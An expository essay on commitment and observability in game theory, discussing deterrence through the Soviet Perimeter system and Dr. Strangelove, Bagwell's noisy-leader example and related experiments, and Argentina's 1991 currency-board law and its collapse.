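On the broadest view, a person can be committed without doing anything. LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment*, a reference entry on an online forum about reasoning, distinguishes "formal" from "effective" pre-commitment. A person pre-commits formally by doing something others can see, such as paying a deposit. If the universe is deterministic, someone who knew enough about you could predict whatever you will do, and in that sense you are already effectively pre-committed to it.

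The idea comes from discussions of Newcomb's problem. A very accurate predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 behind, or nothing if it expected you to take both. You get the million if the predictor can tell that you will leave the $1,000 behind, whether you signed a contract to do so or are simply that sort of person. When predicting what someone will do, it can be reasonable to ignore how she came to be predictable.

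But if being predictable is enough for commitment, then even before he made his bet, the house buyer was committed to paying $18,000, because anyone who understood his incentives could see that he would pay it. The bet only replaced that commitment with another. By the same standard, Clara was committed to not drinking the toxin, even though her problem was that she had no way to change what people could correctly predict about her.

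The effective view includes p₁, the chance that the person will act, but leaves out p₀, the chance that she would have acted anyway. Without p₀, we cannot say what a commitment achieved.

It also leaves out robustness. Suppose a man always takes the 8.15 train, and his neighbours can predict this with 99% accuracy. If someone offered him $50 to take the next one, he would probably accept. The neighbours' predictions were accurate because nobody had given him a reason to do anything else. A perfect predictor would foresee the offer too, but ordinary observers need to know what he would do if circumstances changed.

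### Money spent and options closed

Even a deliberate and expensive act may not bind anyone. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can show that it is serious. It can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or it can tie its hands by making a public threat that would lose its leaders support at home if they backed down. Mobilisation costs the same whether or not the government fights, so paying for it gives the leaders no added reason to fight.

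This matters in the game with Max. Suppose calm Iris wants to deter him and can either burn some money before he chooses or agree to forfeit 4 if she ever accepts a grab.

| What Iris does first | Her payoff if she accepts a grab | Her payoff if she punishes it | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | Accept |
| Burns 2 | 1 | −2 | Accept |
| Agrees to forfeit 4 if she accepts | −1 | 0 | Punish |

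Burning 2 makes both of her choices worse by the same amount, so she still accepts. The forfeit changes which choice is better.

Max can still learn something about a person from seeing them burn money. Suppose he can't tell Rosa from Iris, and grabs unless he sees somebody burn 11. Making him share would raise Iris's payoff from 3 to 13, a gain of only 10, so burning 11 isn't worth it for her. Rosa would gain 13, because she would otherwise punish him and end up with nothing. She burns the money, and Max correctly concludes that she has a temper. Burning it shows that she would punish him without making her any more likely to do so, and it leaves her with 2 of her 13. Iris's forfeit works and costs her nothing, as long as Max knows about it. If he doesn't and grabs anyway, she has to punish him and both get nothing. Fearon found a similar trade-off in his model, where leaders did better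 on average by tying their hands but ran a greater risk of war. A 2026 paper on rival states similarly sorts pledges of restraint into costly signals and foreclosure guarantees.

Fessler and Quintelier complain that research on groups with demanding initiations often confuses demands that only keen members would accept with demands that make it hard to leave. Many real acts both show keenness and make leaving harder, to some degree. The money a couple spend on a lavish wedding is gone whether they stay married or not, so it can show that they were serious but gives them no further reason to stay together. If anything about the day binds them, it is the guests. The price and pain of a gang tattoo are also in the past once it has healed, but a tattoo on the face keeps limiting its owner's choices, because he can't stay neutral in a fight or easily join another gang. A tattoo on the back may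 have hurt just as much, but he can hide it under a shirt.

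## A secret doomsday machine: why others must be able to see the commitment

A gang tattoo does little to bind its owner while he keeps it hidden, but other devices bind people whether or not anyone can see them. An extreme example is the doomsday machine, which would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. Herman Kahn, who did not recommend building one, discussed it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) to examine what a perfect deterrent would need.

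In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has such a machine. It goes off if the country is attacked or if anyone tampers with it. Skyrms (2008), in *Commitment*, explains that the builders added the tampering rule to guard against their own second thoughts. After an attack, the Soviets would want to switch the machine off, because it would hurt them even more. An enemy who expected them to switch it off would not be deterred.

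Skyrms finds the same problem in real nuclear strategy. Kahn often opened discussions of massive retaliation by asking people to assume that the president had just heard that a multimegaton bomb had fallen on New York. Retaliating then can't save the city, just as drinking the toxin can't earn Clara money she already has.

In the film, a rogue American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and the president learns of the machine only after the bombers are on their way. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) quotes Dr. Strangelove's protest that the whole point is lost "if you keep it a secret". The Soviet ambassador replies that the premier was going to announce it on Monday. One bomber gets through and sets off the machine.

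### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union had a real system, called Perimeter, for launching its missiles after an attack had cut the leadership off from its forces. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes command missiles that would transmit launch orders to clusters of intercontinental missiles. People could launch the command missiles manually. The Soviets also considered an automatic trigger, often called "Dead Hand", that would sense the light, seismic shock, radiation or change in atmospheric density caused by a nuclear strike.

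Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the automatic trigger ever came into use. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored such systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes a 1993 interview with Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist who said he and his subordinates had designed the trigger. He said two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev rejected it on a general's advice, and it "was never realized". Yet Burr and Savranskaya report that several interviewees said the trigger was in place, to be switched on only in a crisis. Surikov's account survives only in the interviewer's notes, but he had little reason to invent the rejection of his own project.

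A 2009 post on Daily Kos, a community blog, describes the system in more detail but is less authoritative. Three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. They could launch the command missiles only after checking that somebody had switched the system on, that they had lost contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders, and that seismic and other evidence showed nuclear strikes.

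If officers had the final say over Perimeter, they could have second thoughts, which the film's machine did not allow. If three officers all had to agree, and each had an independent 90% chance of going ahead, the chance of retaliation would be about 73%. That should still deter an attacker with a great deal to lose, and the officers, unlike a set of sensors, might recognise a false alarm.

Perimeter became public knowledge gradually. Experts on the Russian military have written about it since the early 1990s, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* It attracted much wider attention in September 2009, when the journalist Nicholas Thompson published an article about it. Smith notes that neither George Shultz, a former secretary of state, nor James Woolsey, a former CIA director, had heard of it when Thompson asked them. Thompson said in a radio interview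 carried by KPBS (2009) that the system still existed but, as far as he understood, was not on hair-trigger alert. A retired Russian general later said that Russia had modernised it, in an interview translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*

### Reasons for secrecy

The United States had its own system, which kept aircraft in the sky 24 hours a day. Thompson thought its effect was not very different from Perimeter's, but the Americans told the Soviets about theirs to deter them.

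Perhaps the Soviet system was meant to influence Soviet leaders. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a hobbyists' site, attributes this explanation to Yarynich, a former colonel who helped develop Perimeter. He described it as a buffer against hasty decisions based on unverified information. This is a thin source, but Surikov's interview makes the explanation plausible. He said that the Soviet posture was basically to strike first in a crisis, because the best-informed leaders didn't believe their forces could absorb an attack and then respond. (Other officials insisted that this was never official doctrine.)

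Suppose radar shows incoming missiles, and the leaders must decide whether to launch before they know if the warning is real. They value retaliating against a real attack at 10 and launching on a false alarm at −90. If waiting means losing the power to retaliate, they should launch when they are more than 90% sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter would retaliate for them nine times out of ten, launching immediately against a real attack is worth only 1 more than waiting, so they should wait unless they are about 99% sure.

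For this purpose, the leaders in Moscow had to understand Perimeter, but hiding it from Washington did no harm. Like the saver who locks up her money, the leaders were trying to restrain what they would do at a later, more frightening moment.

That doesn't explain why the Soviets gave up the chance to deter the Americans as well. Secrecy may have protected the system, because an enemy who knows about a bunker can look for it and aim at it, but a government can reveal that a system exists without saying where it is. An announcement might also have revealed how little the Soviets trusted their other forces.

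### Binding and belief

An observer can be wrong about whether a device binds someone. In the version of chicken where Ben moves first, Ann can throw out her steering wheel, or she can bluff by throwing out a spare. Ann's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Ben believes Ann can't turn | Ben believes Ann can turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ann can't turn | Binding and seen: Ben swerves (1, −1) | Binding and unseen: they crash (−10, −10) |
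| Ann can turn | Bluff: Ben swerves (1, −1) | Neither: Ann swerves (−1, 1) |

If being committed just meant that the observer believes you are, Ann would be committed when she throws out a spare steering wheel and Ben thinks it is her only one. She would not be committed if she had no steering wheel but Ben hadn't noticed. She would also stop being committed when Ben recognised the spare, although nothing about her car had changed. With two observers, one fooled and one not, she would be both committed and uncommitted.

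A definition based only on binding has the opposite problem. It counts the secret machine in the film as a good commitment, although the machine couldn't do what its builders wanted.

The working definition counts an arrangement as a commitment only if it is both binding and seen. A driver with no steering wheel is still committed in the way the teacher with the pension was, even if nobody knows it. But if she wants to influence Ben, he also has to know that the wheel is gone. Since legibility depends on the observer, the same arrangement can be a commitment towards one party and not another. If Yarynich was right, Perimeter was a commitment towards Soviet leaders long before it could be one towards the Americans.

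Given these payoffs, why would anyone bind herself when she could bluff? If Ben believes Ann, she gets 1 either way. If he doesn't, she loses 1 if she was bluffing and 10 if she was really committed. Similarly, a convincing fake doomsday machine would deter as well as a real one, and if deterrence failed, everyone would prefer the fake.

Ann's reason to throw out her own wheel instead of a spare is that a real commitment is usually easier to demonstrate than a fake one, but she should do it only if she is fairly sure that Ben will notice. If she has a 50% chance of fooling him with the spare, bluffing gives her an average of 0. If the chance that he sees and understands the real act is *a*, throwing out her own wheel gives her an average of *a* − 10(1 − *a*), or 11*a* − 10. That is better than bluffing only if *a* is above 10/11, or about 91%. Even if the spare never fooled Ben, so that bluffing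 always gave her −1, *a* would have to be above about 82%.

### Bagwell's example

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even an arbitrarily small chance of error in what the observer sees can remove the benefit of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, two economists who modelled competition between firms. The leader's payoff is listed first.

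| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If they choose at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does, because 6 is more than 5 and 4 is more than 3. The follower can work this out, and her best reply to C is C, which gives her 4 rather than 3. So both play C, and the leader gets 4.

Now suppose the leader moves first and the follower sees his choice perfectly. She replies to S with S, because that gives her 2 rather than 1, and to C with C. The leader therefore gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so he plays S. Once she has replied, he would like to switch to C, which would give him 6, but he has already moved.

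Finally, suppose that the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises, the leader can't play S. If he did, the follower would correctly expect S, so she would treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. But if she plays S whatever the report says, the leader can get 6 instead of 5 by switching to C.

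If the follower is certain that the leader will play C, she likewise ignores any report of S and plays C. The leader then gets 4 from C and 3 from S, so he has no reason to switch. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, and it gives the leader 4, the same as if he could not move first.

Even a report that is wrong only once in a billion times gives the same result, because someone who is already certain of what the leader did learns nothing from any report that could be mistaken.

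### The reply

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which players randomise. His example also has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader keeps nearly all of his advantage. In this equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability 1 − e, where e is the chance of an error. The follower always plays S after a report of S, and plays S with probability (1 − 4e)/(2 − 4e) after a report of C.

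With an error of 1%, the leader plays S 99% of the time. A report of C can mean that he played S and the report was wrong (probability 99% × 1%), or that he played C and the report was right (probability 1% × 99%). These are equally likely, so the follower expects 2.5 from either reply and is willing to randomise. Using the formula, we find that she then plays S 49% of the time.

If the leader plays S, the report is right 99% of the time and he gets 5. Otherwise he gets 5 with probability 49% and 3 with probability 51%, or about 3.98 on average. His overall average is

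0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 3.98 ≈ 4.99.

If he plays C, a correct report gives him 6 with probability 49% and 4 with probability 51%, or about 4.98. A wrong report gives him 6. His average is

0.99 × 4.98 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 4.99.

Since both choices give him the same average, he is willing to randomise too. The 1% chance that he plays C is what gives the follower a reason to pay attention to the report. Turocy finds that this equilibrium exists as long as the report is at least 75% accurate. (It also exists if the report is wrong at least 75% of the time, because the follower can then read it backwards.)

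In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01, so it is not obvious that players would reach the equilibrium the leader prefers. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it. But Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, modelled populations of players who gradually adjust their choices, and in most of their models the players could settle on C. In one class of models with rare random mistakes, the players almost always ended up at C if the population was larger than 1/e, which is 100 people for an error of 1%.

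A more natural solution is to drop the assumption that the follower is certain what the leader will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) argue in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that real people nearly always have some doubt about another person's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so a follower has a reason to look at what the leader did.

In Bagwell's example, a little doubt about the leader is enough to make the follower believe the report. Suppose she thinks that 2% of leaders play C whatever happens. The probability that she faces one of them and gets a correct report of C is 2% × 99%, or 1.98%. The probability that she faces an ordinary leader who played S and gets a mistaken report of C is 98% × 1%, or 0.98%. A report of C is therefore more likely to be right than wrong, so she should believe it and play C. An ordinary leader then gets an average of 4.98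 from S and 4.02 from C, so he plays S every time. Any doubt above 1% would have the same effect.

### Missing the move or not looking

A follower who sometimes sees nothing is less of a problem for commitment than one who sometimes sees something false. In another example from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, the follower either sees the leader's move perfectly, with probability p, or knows that she hasn't seen it. The leader gets 7 if he commits and the follower gives way. If he doesn't commit, he gets 6 when she sees this and 10 when she doesn't, because she then assumes that he has committed and gives way. Not committing therefore gives him an average of 10 − 4p, which is no better than 7 once p reaches 75%. The commitment can work without randomising even if the follower misses it a quarter of the time.

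But the follower may also have to decide whether looking is worth the cost. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in a range of standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader leaves the players with the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't observe him at all. If she is sure that he has committed, she won't pay to check, and then he has no reason to commit. As with Bagwell's result, the problem disappears in models where players are less than perfectly rational.

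### What people do when the signal is noisy

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim with students at Humboldt University in Berlin. They used a game with the same structure, in which the leader earned 4.80 Deutschmarks if both players chose S and 3.20 if both chose C. The leader wrote his choice on a sticker inside an envelope and then drew one of 100 numbered chips to decide whether the report on the outside would be true. The follower read the report and chose before opening the envelope. Each player had a new partner in every round.

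| Accuracy of the report | Rounds | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Inexperienced leaders hesitated to choose S when the report was only 90% accurate, but with practice most of them chose it. Oddly, leaders whose moves were perfectly visible chose S less often than those whose moves were reported with 99% accuracy. Huck and Müller suspected that they got bored with such a simple game, though a concern for fairness may also have contributed.

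In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, followers ignore the report and always play C. In the experiment, they played C after only 16 of the 212 reports of S, or 7.5%. When they could see the leader's actual choice of S, they played C about 10% of the time. They seem to have treated the report like the move itself, and the leaders learned to rely on this. There were too few reports of C to tell whether followers also randomised as van Damme and Hurkens predicted. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four levels of accuracy and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

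A later experiment found that visibility helped leaders less than theory predicts. Gueth, Muller and Spiegel (2006), in *Noisy leadership*, had pairs of players act as competing firms, and the follower saw the leader's output either perfectly or not at all. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their output, but the increase was weak. Followers who saw a leader exploiting his position tended to produce slightly more than was best for themselves, apparently to punish him, and leaders became less aggressive in response.

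### What the observer has to know

An observer who sees the act may still not understand what it does. A satellite photograph of a command missile might not show that the missile was built to transmit orders. Even someone who knew everything about Perimeter's hardware would need to judge whether the officers in the bunker would obey their instructions.

In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Vardy compare followers who can pay to see how much effort a leader has made with followers who can pay to see how effective that effort was. Commitment loses its value when followers can pay to see only the effort, but keeps it when they can pay to see the effectiveness. This fits Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's argument, because a follower who can predict the leader's effort may still be unsure how well it worked, and so has a reason to look.

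It can also matter what each side knows about the other's knowledge. Suppose an American spy had discovered Perimeter without the Soviets knowing. The Americans would have had a new reason not to attack, but the Soviets would still have feared an attack and might have struck first. If the Soviets then learned about the spy without the Americans realizing it, the Soviets could relax, but the Americans would still expect them to be nervous and might keep their own forces on alert.

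These problems disappear if the existence of the system is common knowledge, which means that both sides know about it, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. Some commitments need less. If Ben sees Ann's steering wheel fly out of the window, he should swerve even if she thinks he was looking the other way. But Ann would have no reason to throw it out unless she expected him to see it.

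An observer may also prefer to seem ignorant. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that the follower in such games loses because the leader knows that she knows more, not because she knows more. If she could convince him that she hadn't looked, he would have less reason to commit, since a commitment she hadn't seen couldn't influence her. A public announcement makes ignorance hard to claim. If the premier had given his speech on Monday, the Americans would have heard about the machine and the Soviets would have known that they had, although the Americans would still have needed some evidence that he wasn't bluffing.

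## Argentina's currency law: a visible guarantee that broke

In 1991, Argentina's Congress passed a law guaranteeing that the country's money could be exchanged for dollars at a fixed rate. Unlike Perimeter, which the Soviet Union kept hidden for years, this guarantee was public, and anyone could check it by asking for dollars. It held for more than ten years and then collapsed within weeks. The law was meant to solve a problem that makes ordinary promises about money hard to believe.

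### Why people doubt a promise of low inflation

Suppose a government promises that prices won't rise next year. If workers and firms believe it, they agree on wages that assume stable prices. Once they have signed, the government can gain by letting prices rise, because labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people.

Kydland and Prescott analysed this temptation in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using a model in which unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose that unemployment is normally 5%, that 4% inflation lowers it to 3% if nobody expects it, and that stable prices raise it to 7% if people expected 4% inflation. The government counts 4% inflation as equivalent to one extra percentage point of unemployment.

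| Cost to the government | People expect stable prices | People expect 4% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable prices | 5 | 7 |
| 4% inflation | 3 + 1 = 4 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

Whatever people expect, the government does better by choosing inflation. People can see this, so they expect 4% inflation, and the government gets that inflation without the extra jobs. The loss is 6. If the government could not have chosen inflation, people would have expected stable prices and the loss would have been 5.

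This is time inconsistency, but its cause differs from that of the saver's problem on Friday, when her preferences changed as the pleasure came closer. The government's preferences stay the same, but other people have already acted on their expectations by the time it decides, much as Clara's million was already in the bank when she had to decide about the toxin. Good intentions don't remove the problem. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society of identical households.

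Kydland and Prescott give other examples. A government that doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain may announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But people know it will build dams once the houses are standing, so they build the houses. Similarly, once someone has invented a drug, it is best to let everybody copy it, but inventors who expected that would do less research. Kydland and Prescott attribute this problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect what people decide today. They recommend rules instead of case-by-case decisions, but something must then keep policymakers from abandoning the rules.

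### The law of 1991

Argentines had particular reason to be sceptical. After more than a decade of high inflation and several failed attempts to stop it, prices were rising by 27% a month in February 1991, a rate that would multiply them nearly eighteenfold in a year. These figures come from *Report on the Evaluation of the Role of the IMF in Argentina* (Takagi, Cohen and colleagues, 2004), in which the International Monetary Fund's own evaluation office reconstructed the history of the law and its collapse.

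The Convertibility Law, *Ley 23.928* (1991), took effect on 1 April. It required the central bank to sell dollars at 10,000 australes each and to withdraw those australes from circulation. A new peso replaced 10,000 australes in January 1992, making the rate one peso to the dollar. The central bank's reserves had to be worth at least as much as all the cash in circulation plus other banks' deposits with it, and courts could not seize those reserves. The law also banned clauses that raised payments automatically with inflation, even in contracts already signed.

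The reserve rule was meant to stop the government from printing money to pay its bills, since every new peso needed a dollar behind it. But up to a third of the reserves could be Argentine government bonds payable in dollars (De la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs*, 2003).

A central banker could not ignore these rules, but a later Congress could change them. The main deterrent to changing them was the contracts that people signed because of the law. A shopkeeper who earned 2,000 pesos a month and paid $500 a month on a dollar mortgage would spend a quarter of her income on it at one peso to the dollar. At 3.4 pesos, the rate at the end of 2002, she would spend 85%. With many such borrowers, a devaluation would ruin households, firms and the banks that had lent to them.

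In the terms used for the house buyer's bet, this was a soft device whose forfeit grew with every dollar loan. De la Torre and colleagues compare it to Cortés burning his ships. Officials could have made it more expensive for banks to lend dollars to people who earned pesos, but that would have suggested they expected a devaluation. They mostly left dollar lending alone, and even private utility companies could set their prices in dollars. Unlike the house buyer, the government would not bear most of the forfeit itself. The prospect of ruining borrowers deterred politicians only as far as they cared about those borrowers or feared their votes.

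Politicians feared losing votes if they abandoned the law. Monthly inflation fell to 2.8% by May 1991, and annual inflation fell to single digits by 1993. The law became so popular that in the 1999 election even the main opposition party promised to keep it.

By then the guarantee had also passed a severe test. When Mexico devalued in December 1994, frightened savers withdrew almost a fifth of Argentina's bank deposits within weeks. The government responded by cutting public wages and raising value-added tax from 18% to 21%, two months before a presidential election. A government that could devalue freely would have had little reason to do that. The peg held, and the president was re-elected.

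### How the guarantee came apart

From 1998, several shocks hit Argentina together. Foreign lenders withdrew from poorer countries after Russia defaulted, the dollar rose against the euro, and Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued in January 1999. Argentina's goods became too expensive, and because the peso could not fall, wages and prices had to fall instead. They fell slowly, and the economy shrank. Public debt rose from 38% of national income at the end of 1997 to 62% at the end of 2001.

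In March 2001, two economy ministers resigned within 20 days. The job then went to Domingo Cavallo, who had been economy minister when Congress passed the currency law. Congress gave him emergency powers. The table combines the chronology by Takagi and colleagues with the analysis by de la Torre and colleagues.

| Date | What gave way |
|---|---|
| April 2001 | The limit on creating pesos. Cavallo changed the central bank's charter so that it could lend to banks against unlimited amounts of government debt. |
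| June 2001 | The single exchange rate. Exporters received a subsidy and importers paid a duty, which amounted to a devaluation for trade. |
| During 2001 | The ban on printing money to pay bills. The federal and provincial governments paid people in small bonds that circulated like cash. |
| 1 December 2001 | Access to deposits. The government limited cash withdrawals and transfers abroad. |
| 23 December 2001 | The public debt. A new president announced a partial default, three days after his elected predecessor had resigned amid deadly protests. |
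| 6 January 2002 | The one-to-one rate itself. |

The official exchange rate was the most visible part of the guarantee and lasted longest. It did not change until January 2002, although the small bonds already amounted to about 26% of the pesos in circulation. The April change mattered mainly as a signal, because the central bank never accepted more government debt during 2001 than the old limit allowed.

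The new official rate for trade was 1.40 pesos to the dollar. By 25 March a dollar cost 4 pesos on the open market. The government converted dollar bank loans into pesos at one to one, which rescued borrowers like the shopkeeper. It converted dollar deposits at 1.40. The economy shrank by 11% in 2002, and unemployment rose above 20%.

Takagi and colleagues mainly blame the combination of a rigid exchange rate and a government that could not control its spending. The exchange rate and the reserves were easy to observe, but the government's ability to keep paying for them was much harder to judge. For example, courts kept ordering the state to pay old debts, such as unpaid pensions, which added more than 2% of national income a year to what it owed but did not appear in the annual deficit. In October 1998, when the economy was already shrinking, the head of the IMF called Argentina's recent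 experience "exemplary".

### Reading the guarantee from interest rates

Savers could hold pesos or dollars in the same Argentine bank, so the difference between the two interest rates gives a rough measure of how much they trusted the peg. Suppose a devaluation would cost people holding pesos 30% of their money in dollar terms. If the yearly chance of one is *p*, a peso saver loses 0.3*p* a year on average and needs that much extra interest. A gap of one percentage point therefore implies

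*p* = 1% / 30% ≈ 3%.

This estimate assumes that savers care only about the average return, and it depends heavily on the size of the loss they expect. If they expected the peso to fall to 3.4 to the dollar, a loss of about 71%, the same gap would imply a yearly chance of only 1.4%.

The gap widened sharply during the Mexican crisis and began to shrink in late 1995. From early 1996 to the third quarter of 1997, according to Takagi and colleagues, it ranged from about zero to just under two points. If lenders expected to lose 30% in a devaluation, that implies a yearly chance of devaluation below 7%. The gap rose again in later periods of turmoil and soared after April 2001. Schmukler and Servén (2002), in *Pricing Currency Risk Under Currency Boards*, found that the extra return on pesos was almost always positive, so investors never fully believed the promise. In calm periods, the extra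 return was usually larger for longer loans, as one would expect if lenders thought the peg was safe for now but not forever. In a crisis, the difference between short and long loans shrank or reversed.

The measure has faults. An earlier version of their paper, from the same year, reports that the gap varied between markets and that currency traders usually demanded more than banks did, especially in crises. The measure can also miss a risk shared by both kinds of deposit. On paper, someone with $1,000 in the bank ended up with 1,400 pesos, worth $350 at the March 2002 peak, while someone with 1,000 pesos had $250. The dollar saver lost nearly as much as the peso saver, and the gap between their interest rates could reflect only the difference between their losses.

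De la Torre and colleagues found that, at the 50 largest banks, peso current and savings accounts shrank by an average of 34% between December 2000 and November 2001, while dollar ones grew by about 25%. Savers were leaving the peso before they left the banks, which suggests that at first they doubted the exchange rate more than they doubted their banks.

### Whether any law could have held

Some defenders of currency boards say Argentina never had one. Under a strict currency board, foreign assets back all the local money and the authorities have no discretion. In Schuler's (2005) collection of economists' statements, David Altig of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland says Argentina's arrangement was not a pure currency board. The Dallas Fed wrote in 1995 that the arrangement had operated very much like one.

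The slack in the law probably mattered less than this dispute suggests. The state ran out of money, and when nobody would lend to it, it issued substitutes for cash. A stricter reserve rule would not have raised more tax revenue or stopped a province from paying its teachers in bonds.

A more basic objection is that no domestic law can bind a state that can repeal it. Eduardo Duhalde, one of the signatories of the Convertibility Law, announced its end as president in January 2002. The law's text barred anyone from claiming irrevocable rights against it, which allowed Congress to cancel inflation clauses in existing contracts. The government overrode dollar contracts in much the same way eleven years later.

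Later governments kept the parts of the law that suited them. A 2005 decree allowed the government to use spare reserves to repay international lenders, and Congress abolished the reserve requirement altogether with *Ley 26739* (2012). But the ban on inflation clauses passed into the emergency law of 2002 and survived, as a columnist in El Cronista complains.

The objection shows that the law was not a hard device, but not that the law bound nobody. The house buyer could also pay $18,000 if he was willing to lose his forfeit. Fernando de la Rúa, who became president in December 1999, had not written the law and inherited an economy that a devaluation would have helped in some ways. He still kept the peg for two years, even though doing so caused enormous harm. Argentina could repeal the law, but its governments had spent a decade increasing the losses that repeal would cause.

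### Ecuador gives up its currency

A state can go further and abolish its own money. Ecuador adopted the dollar in January 2000 under President Jamil Mahuad. The arrangement had lasted through eight governments by January 2025 (Latin America Reports, 2025) and reached its 26th anniversary a year later (CuencaHighLife, 2026). In February 2026, The Rio Times (2026) reported record reserves of $11.86 billion, though critics noted that Ecuador had borrowed $6.6 billion from the IMF.

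Leaving the dollar is harder for Ecuador than ending the peg was for Argentina. Argentina already had pesos in circulation and only had to change their exchange rate, while Ecuador would have to issue a new currency and persuade people to take it. Politicians could still move toward this gradually, for example through the electronic "ecuadollar" that a former minister proposed. In March 2025, shortly before an election run-off, President Daniel Noboa issued a decree confirming the dollar as the only official currency. IntelliNews reports that he also called for a constitutional reform on monetary policy. The decree alone adds little, because a later president could issue another one. Changing the constitution would make reversal harder.

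De la Torre and colleagues doubt that adopting the dollar would have saved Argentina, because governments short of cash could still have issued their small bonds. Bank deposits would not have been completely safe either. *Le Currency Board à travers l'expérience de l'Argentine* (2003) points out that dollar deposits in local banks are not the same as actual dollars and can lose value even in a country with no currency of its own.

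Ecuador's record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because an arrangement with a 3% chance of failing each year still has a 45% chance of lasting 26 years.

### Highly likely for how long, and against what

The same arithmetic shows a gap in the working definition. With a 3% yearly chance of failure, a guarantee is 97% likely to last one year, 74% likely to last ten and 40% likely to last thirty. The lender who needed to be 91% sure of repayment would accept it for a one-year loan but not for a ten-year one. Argentina's law could therefore be a commitment to a saver who opened a one-year account in 1996 but not to a bank that granted a twenty-year mortgage on the same day.

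The yearly chance that a guarantee breaks isn't constant, either. It depends on which shocks occur, so anyone who calls a guarantee robust has to say which shocks it can withstand. Argentina's peg survived a run on its banks in 1995, when the government could still borrow and the recession was short, but not a long recession combined with a strong dollar and the loss of its lenders.

The collapse alone does not prove that the commitment was never real, just as one failed loan does not prove that the lender was wrong to expect repayment. How governments acted before the collapse is better evidence. Argentina's history suggested that, without the law, a government under pressure would soon start printing money, but under the law governments raised taxes before an election and endured years of recession instead. In the notation used for the game of chicken, p₁ was well above p₀ for most of the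 decade, though never as close to 1 as the law's drafters claimed.

### Leaving a way out

If some shocks will break a guarantee anyway, the government making it could state in advance which ones release it from its promise. Such an escape clause might have allowed Argentina to devalue if, say, the dollar rose by a fifth against the currencies of Argentina's trading partners. The Convertibility Law allowed the peso only to rise against the dollar. The central bank had to sell dollars at one peso each but could buy them for less, so the peso could become worth more than a dollar.

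Suppose a severe shock comes once in 20 years. Keeping the peg through it would cost the country 30, leaving under an escape clause would cost 10, and leaving without one would cost 50, because nobody had written contracts with a devaluation in mind. Without a clause, the government would keep the peg at a cost of 30. The clause would therefore save 20 once in 20 years, or 1 a year on average, so it is worth having if the doubts it creates cost less than 1 a year in higher interest rates. The lack of a clause would not stop the government from leaving if a worse shock raised the cost of keeping the peg to 60, since leaving would cost 50.

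It is hard to write a clause that a government can use only when it should. If the government can declare the emergency itself, people will expect it to do so whenever inflation is tempting, and the original problem returns. The trigger needs to be something that everyone can observe and the government can't control, such as the dollar's value against other currencies rather than Argentina's own budget deficit. The clause also has to be simple enough for ordinary savers to understand, or they will find it harder to tell what the government has guaranteed.

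The IMF had a similar problem with its own promises. Argentina missed its annual deficit targets every year from 1994, and the IMF kept granting waivers and lending. Takagi and colleagues recommended "stop-loss rules", criteria set at the start of a crisis for deciding whether a strategy has failed. The IMF's staff replied that a single number could not be used to judge whether a programme was still viable, and they did not want the board to give up its power to grant waivers. The evaluators answered that this discretion makes it hard to refuse a country's request and encourages the country to delay changes in the hope of another favour.

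Argentina's experience supports at least some limits agreed in advance, though both sides have a point. De la Torre and colleagues suggest a narrower limit for banks. Once withdrawals had used up a set share of a bank's reserves, a clause would automatically delay repayment of its long-term deposits and keep the remaining cash for current accounts, so people could still pay their bills. Savers would know about this possibility when they chose a long-term account and could demand higher interest for it.

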